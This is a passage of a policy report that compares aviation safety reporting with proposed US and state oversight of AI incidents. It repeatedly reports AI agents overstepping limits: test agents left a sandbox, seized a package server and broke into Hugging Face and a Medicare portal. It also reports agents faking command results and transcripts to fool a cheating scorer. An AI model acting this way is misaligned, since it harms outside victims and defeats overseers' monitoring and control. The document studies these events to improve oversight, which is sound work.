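The controllers' proposal came from a working group that tower staff formed with local helicopter operators after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. The group suggested moving Route 4 or removing the stretch beside the airport. Members told the NTSB they never learned why senior managers didn't adopt the proposal. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules use that word for traffic on the ground. Here, as at OpenAI in June, the information had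 reached people with the authority to act.

The Army lacked the information it needed to act. In the 13 months ending the day after the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through that stretch of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Defense Department policy called for a program to analyze flight data, but an Army official told the NTSB that nobody had funded one. Helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that simply telling the people involved would have done some good years earlier.

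The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. These proposals are sensible, but a definition doesn't oblige anyone to act. A rule that a set number of encounters triggers a review, and that a named official must publish a response, would have been harder to ignore. It would also have produced false alarms, and the number is easier to choose for Reagan airport now than it was in 2024, because the NTSB's analysts knew which airport and which kind of aircraft to look at.

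One accident isn't enough to judge whether aviation's monitoring is worth having, because the crashes that monitoring prevents never produce an accident report. For example, a NASA alert might prevent a crash by leading an airport to repaint a confusing taxiway.

### Learning and punishment in nine industries

Aviation keeps its systems for learning separate from its systems for enforcement. Wei and Heim found the same pattern elsewhere when they compared US incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. A single system could in theory serve both learning and accountability, but they found that such systems are rare because the two aims require conflicting designs. A voluntary system needs people to describe their own mistakes, and few will do that if whoever receives the report can fine them. A government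 that wants both may have to build two systems. CSET reaches a similar view and recommends a combination of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting.

Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, and these can work. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average after US states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But companies look for gaps in the wording. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. When their regulator asked for documents on safety defects, car manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that the faults concerned safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for a fault that it had denied was a safety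 issue.

Agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the voluntary systems, and Wei and Heim treat NASA's as the gold standard. The railroad regulator set up a close copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral host evidently weren't enough. The FAA had also involved the industry in the design from the start, and the unions backed its programs.

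Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting and did not set out to measure whether its benefits exceed its costs. Their comparison is therefore a better guide to how to build a reporting system than to whether to build one.

### The case for and against safe harbors

A safe harbor is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against whoever made it, or to limit that use. The main argument for one is that regulators wouldn't get the information otherwise. If a pilot misreads the altimeter and corrects himself in time, only he knows. An investigator would never look into it, since nothing happened, and an inspector would have to be in the cockpit to notice. With a safe harbor, the FAA gives up a penalty it would rarely have imposed and learns that altimeters are easy to misread.

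The argument against is that some people deserve the penalty. A safe harbor can turn into a cheap way for a company to excuse conduct that it profits from, especially if filing a report blocks the use of evidence that the authorities could have found for themselves. It can also deprive victims of proof. And confidentiality spreads: the terms that make airlines willing to pool their data also keep the NTSB away from it. (This explains only a little of the Washington failure, since the radar records belonged to the FAA.)

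Aviation meets most of these objections by promising only limited protection. The promise protects the report, but the FAA can still prove the violation from radar or witnesses. It excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate acts, and repeat offenders get no waiver of penalties. Similar terms at OpenAI would have covered a prompt report about the agents' notes on the package server in May, or about the takeover of that server in June. They would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed an outsider and may have been a crime. The decision to resume testing on July 7 is a less clear case, because it was deliberate but the staff who made it believed they had fixed the problem.

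A narrow safe harbor for near misses seems worth having despite its drawbacks, but one that also covered incidents or made the underlying logs inaccessible would mostly benefit the companies.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Removing names from reports protects AI developers much less than it protects pilots. A report about a confused crew at a busy airport could come from any of thousands of people at dozens of airlines. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers of a report that described a hacking exercise, a package server and agents leaving each other notes would have had few companies to guess among. The details that identify a company are often the ones other developers need. Sharing can still work in a small industry (nuclear operators, for example, exchange their operating experience), but participants have to accept that the others will know who they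 are.

NASA's method might still give individual employees some anonymity from the public, but their managers could often guess the source because only a few people would have been on duty. The waiver would also be of little use to AI engineers, since it saves pilots from losing a license and engineers don't need one. They have more to fear from their employers, so the closer model is the rule that stops an airline from disciplining an employee over an accepted report. Wei and Heim point out that unions help run those airline programs and that the AI industry has almost no unions. They also expect competition to make developers reluctant to share, and worry that a relationship as close as the FAA's with the airlines could let the industry steer its regulator.

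A harder problem is that AI has no settled standard of safe operation. The Black Hawk was above its 200-foot limit, and anyone with the data could see that half of the flights before it had been too. No comparable limit exists for an agent that looks for passwords in 12 tasks out of 500. Without one, "inadvertent violation" has little meaning, an automated system has no criterion for what to flag, and a developer can honestly see as normal behavior that alarms an inspector. Even aviation, after decades of altitude limits and separation rules, still had no definition of "too close." An AI oversight body could also begin with incomplete standards. It could list a few events that everyone agrees are bad, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and add to the list as reports come in.

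AI has an advantage in its records, because an airliner's recorder stores measurements, while an agent's log can contain every command it gave and much of its written reasoning. These records can also be searched quickly. Anthropic reviewed those from all of its cyber test runs in about nine days at most. This makes the ASIAS approach, in which software searches everything, more promising for AI than NASA's, in which a person has to notice something and choose to report it. But ASIAS would have to be much faster. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face 60 days after they left their first note on the package server. If a warning had taken the three to six months that PSA described, it would have reached other developers one to four months after the break-in.

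## A proposed US board to investigate AI and cyber incidents

The Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in September 2026, would create a board similar to the National Transportation Safety Board for cyberattacks, including those that AI agents carry out. The board would investigate attacks and publish its findings but couldn't regulate anyone. This bill comes closest of the 2026 American proposals to creating a purely investigative body, though parts of it apply before any harm occurs.

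### Members, powers and status

The president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation, according to Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). They would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could come from the same party. The board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce and have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over records.

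The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had no subpoena power, and their terms did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A board with subpoena power could have asked about that anyway, and could have requested records of every similar event in OpenAI's files, which by mid-August included the Medicare intrusion. Markey argues that the bill is needed because "we cannot depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures".

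Which events the board would investigate is less clear. Johnson says it would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, describes a wider scope that includes major cybersecurity incidents on federal civilian systems and on other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, but the US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so the break-in there would probably have qualified. The Medicare portal belongs to a foreign government, so the board might have had no jurisdiction over that case, even though the agent belonged to an American company.

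The board would publish its findings and recommendations at the end of an inquiry. It couldn't fine companies or order them to change anything, and it would work separately from regulators, "without assigning legal fault or liability".

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a hearing or a vote on the bill. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January and would then have to be reintroduced. But the idea has support in both parties. On November 18, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, this board would also have no regulatory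 or enforcement power, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

### What Markey's board could do before an incident

The board could examine near misses, meaning "narrowly averted" unauthorized hacks by agents. It could also examine failures of regulatory oversight and weaknesses that run across a whole sector or through the AI supply chain.

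The board would learn of some near misses through a voluntary, anonymized reporting system open to organizations and individuals. According to ExecutiveGov, the system would cover events that could have disrupted critical communications or commerce systems, or exposed sensitive information. Heron's attempt with the expired password might count, since the supplier's server held hospital orders. The takeover of OpenAI's package server might also count, though OpenAI or one of its employees would have had to choose to report it.

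Anonymity would work better for possible victims than for frontier developers. There are thousands of hospitals and water utilities, so an anonymous report from one would reveal little about who sent it. If several reported the same unusual login attempts in one month, the board could suspect a common source that none of them could see alone.

The board's power to study a whole sector may matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and the board could examine how every developer seals such environments. But developers might not have to answer its questions. ExecutiveGov describes the subpoenas as a tool for conducting investigations, and a developer that had no incident would probably argue that a general study isn't one. If the board won that argument, it could demand test reports from the whole industry before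 anything went wrong; otherwise, it would depend on developers to volunteer them.

Even on the generous reading, the board couldn't require a developer to let it test an unreleased model before an incident, and it couldn't have stopped OpenAI from restarting its cyber tests on July 7. Other bills go further. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) has published a bill that pairs an AI Risk Board with testing before public release. But a rule tied to release might well not have covered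 the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems offered to third parties, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The break-in began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not cover the event that prompted it. Markey's board would handle such a case better because its jurisdiction depends mainly on whose systems the agent got into, and much less on what the developer was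 doing at the time.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board of this kind, for cyberattacks in general. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and DHS set it up in February 2022. Its 15 members came from government and the private sector, and some kept full-time jobs at companies (The Washington Times, 2024). The board had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate.

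The board published three reports. The first, in July 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many other programs. Biden's order had told the board to start instead with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into federal agencies through a software update. The second report, in August 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who got into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers.

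The third report, published in April 2024, is the best example of what a board without legal powers can achieve. It examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. The hackers forged logins with a Microsoft signing key that dated from 2016. The State Department noticed the intrusion, partly because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than most customers had. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

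It also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company said that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. In November it admitted to the board that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until the following March, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would.

A month after the report came out, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. In June 2024 its president told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had found. This was a substantial response to a board that couldn't compel anyone to act. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the federal government, and a company with less government business at stake might have ignored the board.

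DHS had meanwhile asked Congress to write the board into law, through *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), and to give it subpoena power. The Washington Times noted that, awkwardly, some of the people gaining investigative powers would be technology executives. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Herr (2024) urged patience. He said that the first US body for investigating air accidents dated from the 1920s, and that the present one did not emerge until the 1970s, after significant battles over its membership, size and independence. Congress did not pass the bill.

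The board operated for another year, until DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. Four Democratic senators later asked the homeland security secretary to restore the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

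DHS could end the inquiry with a memo because the board existed only under an executive order. A law would have required the department to keep a board, though perhaps not the same members. Members of Markey's proposed board would be harder to dismiss because they would have fixed terms and Senate approval. But those protections have limits. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair before the vice chair's term had ended. A president who dislikes an investigative board can also leave its seats empty, and Congress can refuse to fund it.

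The ROOT CAUSE Act would give its board a basis in law, but would put it back inside DHS, because CISA is part of that department. The board would sometimes have to examine whether CISA itself had missed something. Publishing criteria for choosing cases would help a little. Such a rule would at least have required someone to explain why the first board reviewed Log4j instead of SolarWinds, a hack that had embarrassed the government.

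### The case for a board that only investigates

People should be more willing to talk to a board that can't punish them, including the engineers who built a test environment and usually know best why an agent got out of it. The Microsoft inquiry suggests that a board without sanctions can still be highly critical, since the company cooperated and still got a scathing report. Markey's no-fault clause on its own would protect the engineers less than the law that keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, because a victim's lawyer could still quote the facts from a report that doesn't assign fault.

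The government would also give up fewer prosecutions than one might think. The federal computer fraud law requires intent to access a computer without authorization, and in many of the recent cases no human had asked the agent to hack anything, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House committee in December that the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". He wants the law to hold companies to reasonable care when they design sandboxes and issue credentials. A board could establish what those decisions were and leave a court to decide who is to blame.

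A body that also approves model releases would have little time for investigations. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government missed its own deadline. Staff facing that deadline would be unlikely to spend months investigating how someone stole a signing key.

The approver would also have a reason to defend its earlier decisions, as the FAA did with its helicopter route. Markey's board would not approve models, so if the NSA had cleared one that later broke into a hospital, the board could examine the NSA's review without defending an approval of its own. The board's near-miss system weakens this advantage slightly. If someone had reported the agents' notes on OpenAI's package server in May and the board had done nothing, it would have had to explain its own inaction in July.

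Speed may be another advantage of a board, because its recommendations don't have to go through rulemaking, although companies can ignore them. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, doubted the value of AI rules that take two or three years to write, because the technology will have changed by then. He was arguing against new regulation in general rather than for a board.

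### The case against

An investigation can't undo some harms, such as those that would follow if an AI model helped someone spread a dangerous virus. Aviation can learn from crashes because each one leaves the rest of the air travel system working. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, said at the same hearing that Congress should require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. He also asked for incident reports to federal regulators and access for independent evaluators. A board like Markey's could operate alongside these measures but wouldn't replace them.

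Investigation may also be too slow to help with the next incident. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) notes that inquiries into air crashes and oil spills can take years. In the R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, said that timelines alone would make such a body "almost impossible". The Cyber Safety Review Board, which started work after she said this, proved her partly wrong. Its Log4j report took about five months, and its Microsoft report came out less than ten months after the State Department noticed the intrusion. But even on a ten-month schedule, a report on the Hugging Face break-in would appear in the spring of 2027, after developers had trained and released several more models. Interim warnings, like the NTSB's after the Washington collision, would help.

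A harder problem is that a board can subpoena only records that exist. Microsoft has never established how the hackers got its key, and said it no longer had logs that could show the theft. Developers choose what to record and how long to keep it, and state laws on AI incidents also leave gaps in record-keeping. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), but its exception for structured testing might exclude the records that mattered most in July. An investigative board needs a similar rule without that exception.

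A subpoena would be more useful for obtaining records that a company has but doesn't publish. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its August report and opened his own investigation. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas too, but they rarely have forensic engineers on staff, and the results of their investigations depend a good deal on who chairs them.

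No investigator can begin until someone outside the company knows about an incident. A board would have had no reason to ask about the intrusion until OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived in September, unless the board was already looking through OpenAI's records for something else.

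## California, New York and Illinois: incident reports and internal risk assessments

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to tell the state about certain incidents. It also requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks they see inside the company, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect in January 2027.

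### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must report every "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), or alters or copies them, without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
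- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft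 if a person did it.

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth can trigger a report before anyone is harmed, but only if it meets several conditions.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to OES need only include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also send reports, but OES doesn't have to review them.

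The developer doesn't have to tell the victim under either deadline. If the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had qualified for reporting, OpenAI would have had to inform California officials by late August, but the law wouldn't have required them to inform Australia.

### Summaries of internal risks

The law also requires large frontier developers to send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office.

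This is pre-incident monitoring, at least on paper, because the duty doesn't depend on an incident and covers a stage when outsiders usually see nothing. The state could learn from a good summary that a developer's newest unreleased model had passed the company's threshold for dangerous hacking skills, that thousands of copies were working on the company's own code, and how staff supervised them. Over several quarters, an official could see whether the risks were growing faster than the safeguards. By comparing developers, the official might notice that one company monitored all its internal agents and another only a sample.

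But a summary of an assessment reveals much less than the logs, because it can contain only what the company noticed and thought relevant to a catastrophe. Heron's makers could honestly leave out its 12 password searches, because nobody would expect them to lead to 50 deaths. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response didn't appreciate what the agents' message board meant, so an honest summary written in late June might not have mentioned it. The agents also went from seizing the package server to attacking Hugging Face in 15 days, an interval that could easily have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

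The statute also sets no minimum content for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that this kind of rule gives a company a reason to assess its risks less rigorously, or not at all. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they assess and manage risks from internal use. However, each developer writes its own framework and can commit to little in it.

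An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside OES to tell whether the system works. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

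### What the state can do with a report

OES and the state's attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients doesn't include other developers, victims or foreign governments. The permission also doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, which OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The state therefore has clearer authority to tell the federal government about harm that has already happened than about early warnings. Arnold and Llerena criticize such restrictions in state laws because the federal government is usually better placed to act on a national-security risk.

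California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees from its public-records law. Instead, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous description could identify a company, so a cautious office might publish little more than the number of incidents.

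OES must review each incident report that a developer files, but SB 53 doesn't authorize it to demand further documents, question engineers, test the model or order a change. If a report worried its staff, they could pass it on or ask the company for more information, which the company could refuse to give. OES may also adopt a rule that lets developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting system instead, even if California receives nothing under that system.

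The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under this law for failing to do so.

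Employees may also provide early information. The law forbids retaliation against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI responder who thought on June 27 that the cyber test should stop would have had little protection, because he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the test created such a danger. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before passing the bill.

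### Why officials said the break-in didn't qualify

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Two of the four kinds of incident, theft of weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was, although OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents for a while. A third kind, which requires harm from a catastrophic risk, comes closer because the definition includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, as this one was. But the damage was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

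That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena went through this clause in July and found every part of it uncertain.

*Deception against the developer.* In July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The outside researchers have since found that some agents faked command results to fool the automated scorer they expected to check for cheating. The fakes were crude, but making them is fairly close to deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

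One condition in California's law is that the incident occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI wasn't testing for that.

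Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because an attack that cost little money and injured nobody is far from a mass-casualty event. But the clause concerns the level of risk and doesn't require the harm to have happened. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company after recognizing in their reasoning that this was unethical, which is at least some evidence that a more damaging attack is possible. An official could reasonably decide either way on whether the condition is met.

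Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, so the evidence of deception is stronger now than when he spoke. But OES hasn't changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The larger problem is that someone has to investigate an incident to know whether it must be reported. Arnold and Llerena object because reports are meant to give officials the information they need to judge the risk. The developer is also the first to decide whether an incident must be reported, and it can resolve each doubt in its own favor.

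California lost little by not getting a report on the attack, because OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day, two weeks before the state's deadline would have passed. The lack of a report on the package server takeover, which OpenAI recognized on July 5, is a more serious gap. The takeover injured no one and, at the time, would have looked like an internal security problem. Even a broader definition that covered it would not have required a report before the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, because the 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20.

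### Replies and a proposed amendment

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that his previous bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Wiener thought it offered several ways to bring such an event within the law. His claim is hard to verify because no official ever had to apply the bill, and Wiener, who was then running for Congress, had an interest in making it.

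Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Under the law, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on the same three terms. This procedure doesn't cover the definition that caused the trouble, that of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to amend the law to change it.

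On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. It defines these incidents as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise their confidential information. It also wants stronger protections to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

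OpenAI's proposed definition would be a real improvement, because the word "could" would bring in some failed attempts and the definition would remove the argument about deception. But it covers only threats to outsiders, so it would probably still have excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own package server. That was the clearest near miss at the company that has had the most public trouble with its agents.

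### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. A second Hugging Face break-in in 2027 might therefore go unreported in all three states.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, differs mainly in how soon developers must report and who receives the information. The deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases. If that rule had covered the takeover of the package server, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. An official would at least have had time to ask why the tests had resumed.

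The reports go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), DIGIT has general authority to write rules under its law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It could require more detail in a report, but its rules would have to fit the statute's definition of an incident. The department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, whereas California lets a developer pick a different schedule.

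New York may also be better able to understand the information it receives. The state has launched a center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the law. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would take advantage of DIGIT's unusual position within a financial regulator.

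Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, so an outsider will review a company's safety practices even if nobody has reported anything. An auditor could check OpenAI's June 27 decision to let its test continue against its framework, or ask what Heron's managers did about the 12 password searches. However, the audit would probably come months after the decision, and a company with weak commitments can pass a compliance audit by meeting them.

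### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI-policy research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations to American states and the European Union. Three concern what developers report. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Governments would test safe harbors, limited legal protections like those in aviation, to encourage developers to report early and candidly.

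Including near misses is the most valuable of these changes for California, because the law's requirement of death, injury or catastrophic risk excludes far more events than the stage of development does. The law already covers some internal incidents, and its report form includes a question about internal use. Coverage of models early in training still has a gap, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it. A model that had used only half of the 10²⁶-operation threshold might not count yet.

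GovAI also recommends that, after a report, sufficiently serious incidents and near misses be investigated independently. It wants developers to plan repairs, governments to check that they make them, and the lessons to be shared across the industry. OpenAI's July restart, after a repair that held for less than a day, is a good reason to check repairs. Independent investigators would not have had to accept the terms under which the outside researchers left OpenAI's safeguards unexamined. "Sufficiently serious" is another threshold, but officials would apply it after receiving a report, when they know more.

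GovAI also asks for better agent attribution, meaning reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. This would have helped Hugging Face, which publicly described its attacker four days before anyone connected it to OpenAI. It would help victims without forensic staff even more. But an identifying mark works only if the agent can't remove it, and OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and rented machines.

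### Keeping the evidence

GovAI's remaining recommendation is to specify what data developers must preserve. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) identifies the same weakness in all three state laws, which require incident reports but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53's one retention rule requires a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document to keep the full text for five years. The law has no comparable rule for an agent's logs.

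Requiring developers to keep records of every run for a fixed minimum period would work better than a preservation duty that starts when a company discovers an incident. A duty starting at discovery would cost less, but it wouldn't help with incidents that surface late. Anthropic found its earliest intrusion at least 82 days after it happened, and could do so only because it still had the records. A developer that deleted its test logs after 60 days would have had nothing left to preserve, and would still have complied with a duty starting at discovery. The cases so far suggest that the minimum period should be at least six months.

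Requiring AI companies to keep logs would have considerable drawbacks. OpenAI searched billions of runs when it reviewed its records, and logs of work for customers may contain private information. A state could limit the rule to training runs and tests in which agents have tools for reaching other computers. The rule should also cover records that the agents can't write to, such as network traffic, since some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own transcripts. With those limits, the requirement seems well justified, because no later investigation can make up for missing logs.

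### Trust without much verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach of California's SB 53. It argues that governments face a dilemma over evidence. If they regulate early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the reasoning behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

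This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that changes so quickly, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. OES can read that a company monitors its internal agents, but it has no power to see any of the alerts. The attorney general can penalize a false statement but first needs a reason to suspect one. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An Illinois-style audit and a power to request documents would be obvious first steps.

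The Carnegie report has one author who now works at OES, another at Anthropic, and two at GovAI. They know the practical difficulties well, but the report's agreement with GovAI's proposals doesn't independently confirm them.

### Where to set the threshold

The main objection to broader reporting is that officials would miss the important reports among the trivial ones. OES had this in mind when it said that not every cybersecurity incident should be reportable, and the Frontier Model Forum has made the same argument for developers. If one in a million agent runs produced a reportable event, a company with a billion runs would file a thousand reports, possibly in three states. Aviation shows that the danger is real. At Reagan airport, only about one in 1,900 of the controllers' compulsory reports described a close call with a helicopter.

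The current definition has the opposite problem. It excluded the most widely discussed AI incident of the year, and under most of its clauses, an event would probably be in the news before a report was due. An office that receives almost no reports also gets little practice at telling serious ones from routine ones.

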